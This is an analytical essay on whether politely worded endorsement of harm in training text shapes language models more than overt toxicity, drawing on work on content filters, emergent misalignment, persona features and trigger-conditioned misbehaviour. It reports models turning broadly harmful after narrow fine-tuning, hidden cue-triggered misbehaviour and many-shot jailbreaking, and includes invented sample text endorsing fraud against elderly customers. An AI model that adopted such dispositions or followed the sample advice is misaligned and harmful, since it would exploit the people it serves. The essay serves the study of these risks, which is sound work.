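# Whether subtle endorsement of harm shapes language models more than explicit toxicity

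## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and picks up ways of behaving along with grammar and facts. Some of that writing is harmful. Developers have long tried to keep out the openly offensive part, such as slurs, threats and obscenity. Another worry is inoffensive-looking text in which a reasonable-sounding author approves of something bad. Two invented passages show the contrast.

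> Older customers seldom read the small print, and most would rather not discuss it. A considerate shop adds the three-year protection plan at the till and mentions it only if somebody asks. The margin is excellent and the queue keeps moving.

> Stick the damn protection plan on every old fool who shuffles in. The senile bastards never check the bill. And if one of them whines about it, who the hell cares? Take the money.

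Both passages recommend the same small fraud on the same people. The claim is that the courteous one does more to shape a model's values. More exactly, the claim is that subtle endorsement (approval of harm in a calm, civil voice) shapes a model's dispositions more than explicit toxicity (slurs, insults, threats and obscenity visible in the wording) does. A disposition is a tendency to act or answer in a certain way across many situations, rather than a piece of knowledge. Either passage could teach a model that shops slip charges past the elderly. The claim is about whether the model will later advise a shopkeeper to do it, or treat other people's inattention as something to exploit in a quite different setting, such as an insurance form.

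Nobody seems to have stated this whole claim in print, let alone as a tested result. It combines several lines of work. The closest published remark is probably in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on making models less toxic, where Coalson, Bae and colleagues write that automated filters "often fail to capture subtle, context-dependent toxic patterns". They don't claim that the text filters miss affects a model's values more than the text they catch.

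### How training works, and how harm gets a score

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue any sort of document and has no settled character. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding good ones. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller set of texts. It makes up most of post-training, and researchers also use it for experiments because it takes much less computation than pretraining.

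The first stage is much larger than the second. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) were trained on 550 billion tokens of text before post-training, then on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant as a blend of voices from the first stage, the nearest available interpolation of them, with post-training as a light anchor. If that is right, it matters a good deal which voices were in the text and what they approved of.

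Developers who want to remove harmful text need an automatic way to find it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their filtering methods into eight kinds. The crudest are word lists, which remove any sentence that contains a listed term. Toxicity classifiers are models that score a text for toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that most of the recent reports describe their filters in generic terms or not at all, so for many current models outsiders cannot tell what the filters removed.

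The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its *How it Works* page defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and lists further scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and sexually explicit content. This definition concerns manners and doesn't cover whether following a text's advice would hurt anybody. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, describes further limitations. The service scores short texts in isolation, without speaker, target or conversation, and reads only the first 501 characters of each. Jigsaw also retrained it without notice. When researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic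 to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The label "toxic" in an older study therefore depends partly on when the text was scored. Soon nobody will be able to check these labels, because Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Much of the evidence about calm harmful text comes from studies of emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) defines it as misaligned behaviour in contexts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code went on to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers usually report a misalignment rate, the share of sampled answers that a second, grading model marks as harmful.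 *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives a reason to doubt that the fine-tuning merely removes a thin layer of safety training. It reports the same procedure on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the fine-tuning, this version had a misalignment rate of 7%, all of it in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Afterwards it was broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary version was after the same fine-tuning.

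### Stance, register and severity

The two passages about the protection plan differ in only one respect, or nearly so, whereas real texts differ in several at once. The claim is easy to believe partly because it conflates three properties.

Stance is the attitude the author's voice takes toward the harm. The author may endorse it (which includes treating it as normal), depict or report it, or condemn it. Register is tone and style, from calm to abusive. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Any stance can come in any register, as a few more invented sentences about the same petty fraud show.

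| | Calm register | Abusive register |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | "Adding the plan unasked spares everyone a tedious conversation." | "Stick it on the old fools and take the money." |
| Depicts | "In March the shop added the plan to every pensioner's bill." | "'Stick it on the old fools,' the manager told his staff." |
| Condemns | "Adding the plan unasked is theft, however politely one does it." | "Only a thieving bastard would do that to somebody's gran." |

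The claim compares the two cells in the top row. A toxicity score roughly compares the two columns, so it would probably be higher for a furious defence of someone's grandmother than for a polite argument for robbing her.

Other instruments come closer to measuring stance. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sort web pages by intent into pages that discuss a harm ("Topical") and pages that promote it ("Toxic"), across hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. By their count, 2.1 to 4.1% of the text in large web collections promotes harm, and 3.4 to 10.6% only discusses it. Two experts labelled 491 pages by hand, with good agreement, and Perspective caught 51% of the pages in that set that promote harm. Perspective was trained mainly on hate, sexual content and bias, so it may have missed some pages on fraud or health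 disinformation because of their subject. The 49% it missed therefore can't all be assumed to be calm endorsement.

Language models have trouble identifying stance, even with a prompt written for the purpose. Mendu and colleagues' scorer, a long prompt for GPT-4 Omni, found 79% of the harm-promoting pages overall but only 61% of those in the hate and violence category. They attribute the weaker result to pages that report a hateful statement without approving of it, which is the middle row of the table.

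Minder and colleagues measured severity with a classifier that scored the documents in their 500-billion-token collection from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They counted scores of 3 and above as harmful, which came to 5.5% of the tokens. A single score like this helps with filtering, but it's nearly useless for comparing subtle endorsement of harm with explicit toxicity, since a vile insult and a courteous recipe for fraud could both score 3.

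In web text, the three properties are probably correlated with each other and with other properties. Abusive comments tend to be short and often recommend nothing, while calm defences of something bad tend to be longer and to give reasons. If a model trained on the calm defences came out worse than one trained on the abusive comments, the cause could as easily be the length, the reasons or the size of the harm as the courtesy. Only matched texts, like the two about the protection plan, can isolate the effect of register.

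### Hard cases

An essay in favour of eugenics, the programme of improving a population by deciding who may have children, can endorse enormous harm in calm, polite language. A word list might find nothing to match. Perspective would also be a poor safeguard, because Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. Such an essay makes the claim attractive but is a bad test of it. The essay may well do more damage than a foul-mouthed rant about protection plans, but the severity of the harm it endorses would explain that result. The fair comparison is with a foul-mouthed rant in favour of eugenics, and intuition is much less help in judging which of those two would do more damage.

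A nurse who tells a patient to stop pissing about and get that bloody wound looked at today is giving good advice in obscene language. Discourse, which makes forum software, warns in its guide to a Perspective plugin that friendly cursing more easily crosses the threshold of Perspective's standard model. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out a similar problem with slurs, which people also use in order to discuss them. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues checked four pretraining filters against human judgement. Automated systems flagged a sentence about the reception of a Black woman who sang aggressively about sex in the early seventies, which the annotators would have kept. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged in the sample. That figure doesn't measure the problem on the web at large, and may overstate it,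 because there were only two annotators and the 500 sentences over-represented cases on which the automated systems disagreed. Still, the nurse's advice shows that explicit toxicity, if defined by wording, includes coarse speech with no ill will behind it. An experimenter who uses whatever the filter flagged as the abusive half of a comparison has probably diluted it with harmless text, which favours the claim.

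A villain in a novel can endorse harm that the novelist doesn't. The speaker's stance can therefore differ from the author's, and the claim is about endorsement by the author. But a model may not see enough of the text at once to infer the author's stance. In the main part of pretraining, the models of Tice and colleagues processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words. A long monologue can fill that, leaving the hero's reply for the next stretch.

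There is some evidence that depiction alone can change a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues trained a model with added synthetic documents depicting misaligned AI systems, such as news articles, science fiction and film summaries, then asked it to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant. Bad choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions with matching documents and stayed at 40% on questions without them. After post-training, the model with the extra documents did slightly better than the ordinary one. The effect was small and narrow, and the documents were about the same role the model had to play. A villain such as a Victorian landlord is further from that role. Still, the result contradicts a strict distinction in which endorsement teaches values and depiction teaches only facts.

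Deadpan satire is harder to classify. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends, in the tone of an economic pamphlet, that the Irish poor sell their children as food. Read literally, it calmly endorses an atrocity, but informed readers take it as a condemnation. The courteous column about protection plans could be satire too. Readers couldn't tell from its three sentences alone, but they could tell from the magazine's title, the author's other work, or the fact that no serious trade journal would print it. It seems right to label texts by the author's evident purpose. Whether a model recognizes that purpose during training is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between small and large models.

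### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the reasoning behind the claim runs as follows.

1. Models infer authors from text. It is easier to predict how a passage goes on with some representation of who wrote it, and training on the passage changes what the model expects of such people.
2. Calm endorsement bears on the character that the assistant will have, while abuse marks a separate kind of speaker. The future assistant is courteous and gives reasons. So does the author of the business column.
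3. Context confines what abuse teaches. A model learns to be vile after text that looks like an angry comment thread, and elsewhere its behaviour hardly changes.
4. Results from narrow fine-tuning carry over to pretraining.
5. Filters and post-training remove the overt kind of harmful text, or its effects, and leave the subtle kind.

There is a decent rationale for the hypothesis that models infer authors. Minder and colleagues define a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents, and they note that inferring the persona makes the text easier to predict. However, their definition is a problem for the second premise. They observe that a person may write formally at work and casually with friends but have one persona throughout, because the values stay the same. If a model groups authors by their values, it would treat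 the columnist and the ranter as the same kind of person, a cheat, and should learn as much from the rant as from the column. The second premise requires the model to group authors by manner at least as much as by values, and we can't tell from the idea of persona inference alone whether it will.

The third premise has some experimental support, but the support isn't specific to abuse. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 6,000 recipes, of which only the fish recipes, 10 to 30% of the total, were harmful. The models then behaved harmfully at nontrivial rates when a prompt contained a cue related to fish or the sea, such as a remark about a fishing trip, but the behaviour stayed largely hidden otherwise. So context can confine what a model learns from harmful examples. However, the recipes were calm in tone, and if context confines calm lessons as readily as abusive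 ones, the premise doesn't support the claim. The claim needs evidence that context confines abusive lessons more.

Researchers know that there is a gap between fine-tuning evidence and claims about pretraining. In the discussion under *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical work on AI safety), one participant suggests fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents about AI to see whether it turns out worse. The reply is that quite similar evidence already exists, and that the interesting experiment is to scatter such text at random through pretraining data. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on one kind of text in concentrated form, whereas in pretraining the same text is spread thinly among billions of documents, many of which push the model the other way.

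The fifth premise combines two claims, one about filters and one about later training, and Coalson and colleagues report results that bear on each. They trained a one-billion-parameter model called Pythia-1B on ordinary web text, had it continue test prompts, and graded the same continuations with two classifiers, one for explicit toxicity and one for implicit toxicity such as stereotypes and microaggressions. When they filtered toxic documents out of the training text beforehand, the explicit score fell by 36% (from 0.585 to 0.375) and the implicit score by only 26% (from 0.548 to 0.404), which fits the claim about filters. But they used the same classifier to filter the documents and to grade explicit toxicity, which inflates the 36% figure. When they instead fine-tuned the finished model on human preferences, the explicit score fell by 25% and the implicit score by 27%, so later training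 did not reduce explicit toxicity more than implicit toxicity. Both results also come from twenty-token continuations, and a microaggression in one of those is quite different from an essay that approves of fraud.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Li and colleagues, reports an experiment on explicit toxicity. They trained one-billion-parameter models on varying mixtures of clean and toxic text, and found that more toxic text made the untreated model more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards. Developers may therefore be able to remove much of the effect of explicit toxicity. The claim also requires that the effects of calm endorsement be hard to remove, which this experiment did not test.

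### Two readings that need different evidence

"Shapes models more" is ambiguous, and the two things it can mean come apart.

On the per-document reading, one calm text that endorses a harm moves a model's dispositions more than one abusive text that endorses the same harm. On the whole-corpus reading, most of the harmful influence that remains in a finished model, after filtering and later training, is due to subtle text. The difference is easiest to see in a rough formula. For each kind of text, let $n$ be the number of documents on the web, $k$ the share that filters keep, $e$ the effect of one document on the model and $r$ the share of the effect that survives post-training. The influence that remains is then about

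$$n \times k \times e \times r.$$

The per-document reading is a statement about $e$ alone. The whole-corpus reading is about the product. (The formula treats effects as if they simply added up, which they surely don't, but it will do for this purpose.)

Suppose that there are a million documents of each kind, that an abusive document has four times the effect of a calm one, that filters keep 10% of the abusive documents and 90% of the calm ones, and that post-training halves both effects. If a calm document has one unit of effect before post-training, calm text ends up with 450,000 units of influence and abusive text with 200,000. The whole-corpus reading is then true even though the per-document reading is false. The reverse can also happen. If a calm document has twice the effect of an abusive one but calm documents are fifty times rarer, then with the same filters most of the remaining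 influence comes from abuse. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are mostly unknown. Mendu and colleagues report how much web text promotes harm and how much of that text Perspective catches, but they don't break down either figure by register.

Whether the per-document reading is true depends entirely on the explanation about authors and context, not on filters. The whole-corpus reading could be true even if that explanation were wrong, because filters remove explicitly toxic text and leave subtle endorsements of harm.

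To test the per-document reading, researchers would need pairs of texts that match in harm, stance and length but differ in register. They would train otherwise identical models on equal amounts of one register or the other, then compare the models' behaviour on unrelated questions. This is practical in fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have published such a test in pretraining. Testing the whole-corpus reading would take more work. Researchers would have to train a model on a natural web collection with realistic filters and full post-training, find the calm endorsements that got through the filters, and repeat the run without them. Tice and colleagues report that each of their pretraining runs, on models far smaller than commercial ones, took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

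## How a model could infer an author's character from text

The courteous passage about protection plans opens with the remark that older customers seldom read the small print. Its next sentence begins "A considerate shop". A consumer campaigner might continue with "reads it aloud to them", but the columnist writes "adds the three-year protection plan at the till". Grammar and general knowledge allow both, so a model can only predict better by using earlier clues about who is writing. Pretraining favours anything that improves prediction, which is the basic reason to expect persona inference, the hypothesis that a model predicts text by inferring what kind of author wrote it, and generalises from that. This inference needn't involve anything like thought. It only requires that the model's internal numbers differ from one kind of author to another and that the difference affects the next word.

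### Authors in a toy encyclopedia

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave an early statement of the idea and a toy experiment to go with it. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them, without labelling the authors. (The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order.)

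When the trained network generated its own articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and the rest fitted only an O-type author, close to the mixture in the training text. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type statements 89% of the time. Persona inference needs both of these last two results, because the network has to represent the author and that representation has to affect what it writes.

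Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit high or low controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. A reviewer's opinion of a product is a very simple case of stance, but the network learned to represent it from prediction alone.

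Andreas's other example is closer to character. Lin and colleagues wrote questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt began with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither addition contained any information about the questions. Even with the professor prompt, 42% of the answers were not truthful. Andreas says that the known cases cover only narrow parts of belief and intention, and that current models fit the general account only approximately.

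The inference described so far happens within one text, after the model has been trained. A claim about training data also requires that training on some texts changes which authors the model expects in others. This is trivial in the encyclopedia example, because the output directly reflects the mixture of authors. It is less obvious for an assistant, because its conversations with users don't look much like a trade journal or a comment thread.

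### From many authors to one assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how a model could infer a character from its training examples. They write for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and do not claim the idea is original. On their account, pretraining gives a model a large stock of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. A finished assistant's replies are the lines of one such character, which they call the Assistant. When post-training begins, the Assistant might still be helpful, rude or manipulative, with some probability for each, and every training example is evidence about which it is.

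The rule for weighing such evidence is Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{author type} \mid \text{text}) \propto P(\text{text} \mid \text{author type}) \times P(\text{author type}).$$

The last factor is the prior, or how common the type is before one considers the text. The factor before it is the likelihood, or how likely an author of that type is to produce the text. The symbol $\propto$ means that one multiplies the two factors for every type and then rescales the products to add up to one.

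This rule can be applied to the best-known case of emergent misalignment, in which models are fine-tuned on insecure code. A competent, ethical assistant rarely slips security holes into code, so a training answer that contains one is evidence against that type of author. *The Persona Selection Model* lists three types that become more likely: someone malicious, someone who likes to sabotage users, and someone who is generally sarcastic. People like that also behave badly on subjects other than code, and so does the fine-tuned model. The account also explains why models don't become broadly misaligned when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A helpful assistant would write it on request, so the code is no longer evidence of bad character.

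According to Marks and colleagues, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants rather than a single author, and a conversation can shift that distribution again. They also acknowledge that post-training teaches new skills, that a model sometimes breaks character, and that it may simulate the character poorly.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, benign calm authors make up 90% of a pretraining collection, calm authors who approve of harm 2%, and abusive authors 8%. A shopkeeper sends the finished assistant a polite question about how to present the protection plan. Both calm types fit a polite exchange equally well, so each gets a likelihood of 1, while the abusive type gets 0.01. Only the ratios between these likelihoods matter.

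Multiplying gives 0.90, 0.02 and 0.0008, which add up to 0.9208. The two ill-disposed types account for 0.0208 of that, or 2.26%, so the model would continue as an ill-disposed author about once in 44 replies. The table shows how this changes when the collection contains twice as much text of one kind, and when abusive authors fit a polite exchange much better, with a likelihood of 0.5.

| Share of ill-disposed authors | Abusive likelihood 0.01 | Abusive likelihood 0.5 |
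|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 2.26% | 6.25% |
| Twice the abusive text | 2.34% | 10.00% |
| Twice the calm approving text | 4.34% | 8.16% |

With a likelihood of 0.01, abusive text hardly matters. There is four times as much of it as calm approving text, but doubling it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. With a likelihood of 0.5, the abusive text as a whole does more damage than the calm approving text. So if we leave filters and post-training aside, the claim about the whole corpus holds at 0.01 but not at 0.5.

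The per-document reading holds in both columns. Doubling adds four times as much abusive text as calm text, so a fair comparison adds the same small amount of each, such as 0.01. With a likelihood of 0.5, adding that much calm text raises the ill-disposed share from 6.25% to 7.22%, while adding that much abusive text raises it to 6.74%. The calm text has about twice the effect because its likelihood is twice as high. In the other column, the calm text has about a hundred times the effect.

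But these shares only measure how often the model speaks as an ill-disposed author. Suppose that the likelihood is 0.5 and that an abusive author's answers do three times as much harm as a polite cheat's. Counting each of the polite cheat's answers as one unit of harm, the average harm per answer starts at 0.146. Adding 0.01 of calm text raises it to 0.155, and adding 0.01 of abusive text raises it to 0.161, so the per-document order also reverses. The two kinds of text raise the average equally when the abusive author's answers are slightly less than twice as harmful as the polite cheat's. With a likelihood of 0.01, they would have to be about ninety times as harmful.

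The example's result therefore depends mostly on how well an abusive author fits a polite conversation. That fit depends, as the second premise does, on whether the model groups people by manner or by values. If it groups them purely by values, the likelihood is 1, the ill-disposed share is 10%, and a page of either kind of text raises that share by the same amount.

The formula also gives a reason for the second half of the fifth premise, that post-training removes overt harm and leaves subtle harm. An abusive author is unlikely to write a polite answer about pasta or spreadsheets, while a decent adviser and a polite cheat are equally likely to write one. Training on such an answer therefore lowers the weight of abusive authors but leaves the ratio of decent advisers to polite cheats unchanged. Only a question that the two would answer differently, such as the shopkeeper's, can separate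 them, and developers would need many such questions on many subjects.

Real training doesn't follow the formula closely, though. The formula implies that five polite answers would multiply the abusive type's weight by 0.01 five times, leaving practically nothing of it. Yet *The Persona Selection Model* notes that users can still get finished assistants to comply with requests the assistants normally refuse, for instance by filling a long prompt with examples of compliance. The prediction also doesn't fit Coalson and colleagues' small experiment, in which later training lowered explicit and implicit toxicity by about the same proportion.

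### A character inside GPT-4o

The best-known direct evidence that characters play a part comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, a method they call model diffing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations (the numbers in one of its layers as it processes a token) as a combination of a few features from a long list. Theirs had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on any one token. They trained it on activations from the pretrained version of GPT-4o processing pretraining documents, so the features come from before post-training. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, so researchers can add or subtract it while the model is writing.

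The comparison had four steps.

1. They ran both versions of GPT-4o on the same 44 test prompts and recorded how active each feature was.
2. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become after fine-tuning, and kept about a thousand.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became harmful. They also subtracted the strongest ones from the fine-tuned models to see whether the harm went away. They limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out.
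4. They looked up the web documents and chat logs on which each of the ten was most active.

The feature that ranked tenth at step two, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect at step three. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment of the fine-tuned models. Its rise in activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature was already clearly more active at only 5% bad examples, although the misalignment score was still zero. That is roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning shifts weight between characters gradually and the typical answer changes only later.

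Steering a model with a feature shows that the feature affects the harm, but not that it represents a person rather than badness in general. The same paper reports a more specific observation about a version of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After the researchers rewarded the model for incorrect answers, its reasoning sometimes named a character to play, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

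### Harmless examples, whole characters

If a model infers the author behind a text, training it on harmless examples should sometimes make it take on a complete character with its own habits. *The Persona Selection Model* describes two such cases from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). In the first, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. The bird names contain no information about the number of states, and all they have in common is the sort of person who would use them.

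The second case involves the Terminator, a robot who is a killer in the first film of the series and a protector in the second. Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond like the protector. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model behaved like the killer. The training answers were those of the protector, so the killer's behavior came from what the model had already learned about the films.

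This supports the claim in one respect. If harmless text can change a model's character, a filter for harmful content, polite or not, won't catch that text. But neither experiment compares calm text with abusive text, and the killer in the second is not a subtle example of a harmful character.

Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions of these models. This supports the second premise, because the author of a business column would presumably also be near the professional end. But nobody seems to have checked where a professional who recommends cheating the elderly would be.

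### A rival explanation

Narrow training could cause broad misbehaviour without changing the model's estimate of who is speaking. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasts inference about authors with an explanation he calls accumulation, in which training changes whatever internal directions serve the narrow task. Some of these directions also happen to govern other behaviour, so broad misalignment arises as a by-product.

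Nadaf tested the two accounts on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave it the same answers twice, once after an instruction that framed the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that framed the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations over their words came from the description of the speaker. He did this in four unrelated domains, including computer code and sports. The resulting sets of activation directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, which suggests that the model has a common representation of recklessness across subjects.

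He then removed these directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. The misalignment rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% when they were left in. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. When he instead added the directions to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, the rate rose with the amount added, reaching 45.4%. This result is more convincing than the first because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice itself, so the 0.0% may partly reflect how little the model learned from the examples.

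Some of Nadaf's other measurements don't fit the inference account well. That account implies that insecure code should do more damage than the same code presented as teaching material for a security course, because the two suggest different intentions. At the first step of training, he found a difference in that direction, but it was only about 7% of the push towards misaligned answers that both versions shared. Ordinary chat text pushed harder than either. After full training, the insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5 to 8.0%, which is, if anything, the opposite of the predicted order. The rates are low and the model is fairly small, so these results may not show much, but a strong form of persona inference predicts clearly more misaligned answers from the insecure code.

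Nadaf also built a second set of directions in the same way from contrasts in style, and found that about 82% of the persona directions' shared core lay outside the style directions' shared core. This model apparently represents a speaker's recklessness largely separately from how the speaker talks. That counts somewhat against the assumption that models sort authors by manner, and suggests that the likelihood in the worked example is nearer to 0.5 or 1 than to 0.01. The evidence is weak because two properties can have separate directions and still go together in the model's predictions, as height and weight do in a doctor's records. Nadaf also took his directions from a finished assistant, so his results don't show which stage of training produced them.

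Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a character spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on flattery in one domain, such as medicine, and tested them in others. Across many training settings, the rate of bad answers inside the training domain, $p_{\text{in}}$, predicted the rate outside it, $p_{\text{out}}$, by roughly a straight line:

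$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, a standard transformation that stretches out rates near 0 and 100%. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly behaviour outside the domain follows behaviour inside it. Rates of flattery were about equal inside and outside the domain, but unsafe advice spread less completely. For a given pair of domains, models from different developers mostly fell near the same line, as we would expect if they had all learned similar characters from similar text.

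However, the slope also depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. When they trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice and tested the models on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63. When they trained only the last three layers on the same examples, it was 0.37. If fine-tuning simply updated a belief about the author, the choice of layers shouldn't matter so much, so a model can evidently learn a bad habit without fully taking on the corresponding character. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test an abusive character. Doing so would take fairly few resources, and the claim predicts a shallower slope for abuse than for calm bad advice.

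### How much of an assistant is a character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the operating-system view, on which the model is a neutral machine for simulating people and all goals belong to the simulated characters. At the other end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, on which the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Between these is the view that post-training might create a router, a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. If developers trained a model to keep users talking, the router could learn to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention, even though no character has that goal.

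They consider the strictest version of the formula, in which fine-tuning only reweights the authors, somewhat too strong for the evidence. One reason is that post-training creates some features that the pretrained model lacks, though a study they cite puts these at under 1%. Another is an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, a user proposed a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a plan for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model had to continue the user's message with the result of the toss. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A neutral simulator of users should have done the same after post-training, so the Assistant's character had influenced what the model wrote as the user.

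They also warn that the evidence may be biased, because features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. Researchers would then mostly find features that support the account. They expect that much more post-training could make the account less accurate, although they did not think it became less accurate during 2025. If they are right, the comparison between calm and abusive web text will matter less, because less of an assistant's behaviour will come from web authors of any kind.

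### The trouble with the toxic persona

The toxic persona feature is also the most serious evidence against the claim that subtle endorsement of harm shapes models more than explicit toxicity. It is most active on web documents containing what *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes as toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The words most closely aligned with it include "killing", "executions" and "assault". Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, and one to scathing reviews. This suggests that a model builds its harmful characters at least partly from overt text, and that calm bad advice in fine-tuning merely brings them out. Developers who removed only the polite endorsements from their pretraining data and left the abuse might therefore leave the toxic persona in place.

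One weakness of this objection is that the documents on which a feature is most active are not necessarily the ones that produced it. The researchers searched WebText, an open collection of web pages, not the data they had trained the autoencoder on. Finding out what the feature depends on would require either tracing it back to training documents, the kind of problem that *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses, or pretraining a model without the suspect documents.

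The documents are also less abusive than the label suggests. The paper prints excerpts from three of the web pages that most activated the feature. One is a Second World War transcript in which two captured German airmen chat cheerfully about shelling mansions on a mountainside. Another is a mock history of Texas that describes the enslavement of German prisoners as a patriotic measure. The third is a news report on a satirical award for sexist remarks, which quotes a slogan that makes light of rape. All three contain something vile, but none of the printed passages contains a slur, threat or obscenity aimed at anyone. By the definitions used here, the airmen are closer to endorsement in a relaxed register than to explicit toxicity, and the news report depicts the remark without approving of it. Of the three chat log excerpts, two involve crude or offensive requests, and in the third an assistant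 plays a careers adviser who disregards ethics but writes in businesslike prose. Six excerpts are too few to establish what the feature responds to in general, but they show that "toxic" in its name doesn't mean what it means in Perspective's scores.

Other findings also point to a mixture. *The Persona Selection Model* cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' activations for an "evil" character and broke it down into smaller features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Insults are overt, manipulation is usually polite, and conspiracy theories can be written in any tone. One of OpenAI's ten features is for understatement and is associated with words such as "casually" and "harmless". It is more active in models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice than one might expect if the features all represented villains.

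The procedure may also favour blatant characters. Its test prompts include questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and step three keeps the features that produce the most harmful answers. A comically evil character will score very highly for harm on such prompts, but a polite cheat might give an unremarkable answer about ruling the world and cause harm only when someone asks about protection plans.

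These points weaken the objection but don't refute it. Overtly toxic text probably contributes something to the harmful characters that fine-tuning later brings out, and the worked example omits that contribution. The formula starts with a fixed list of author types and only shifts weight among them. It has no term for the text that teaches a model that malicious people exist, or what else they tend to do. If a model learns this mainly from rants and villains' speeches, abusive text could affect even the polite answers of an assistant that never swears.

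## When context limits what a harmful text teaches

A man snaps at a shop assistant, and onlookers take him for an unpleasant person. When they learn that his car has just been towed, they think a little better of him, because the towing accounts for the outburst. This is called explaining away, which means that learning one possible cause was present makes the behaviour weaker evidence for the others. Suppose an unpleasant man snaps on half of his visits to the shop and a pleasant man on one in twenty. An outburst is then ten times as likely from the unpleasant man. Suppose that after a towing the unpleasant man would snap nine times in ten and the pleasant man six times in ten. The outburst is then only one and a half times as likely from the unpleasant man.

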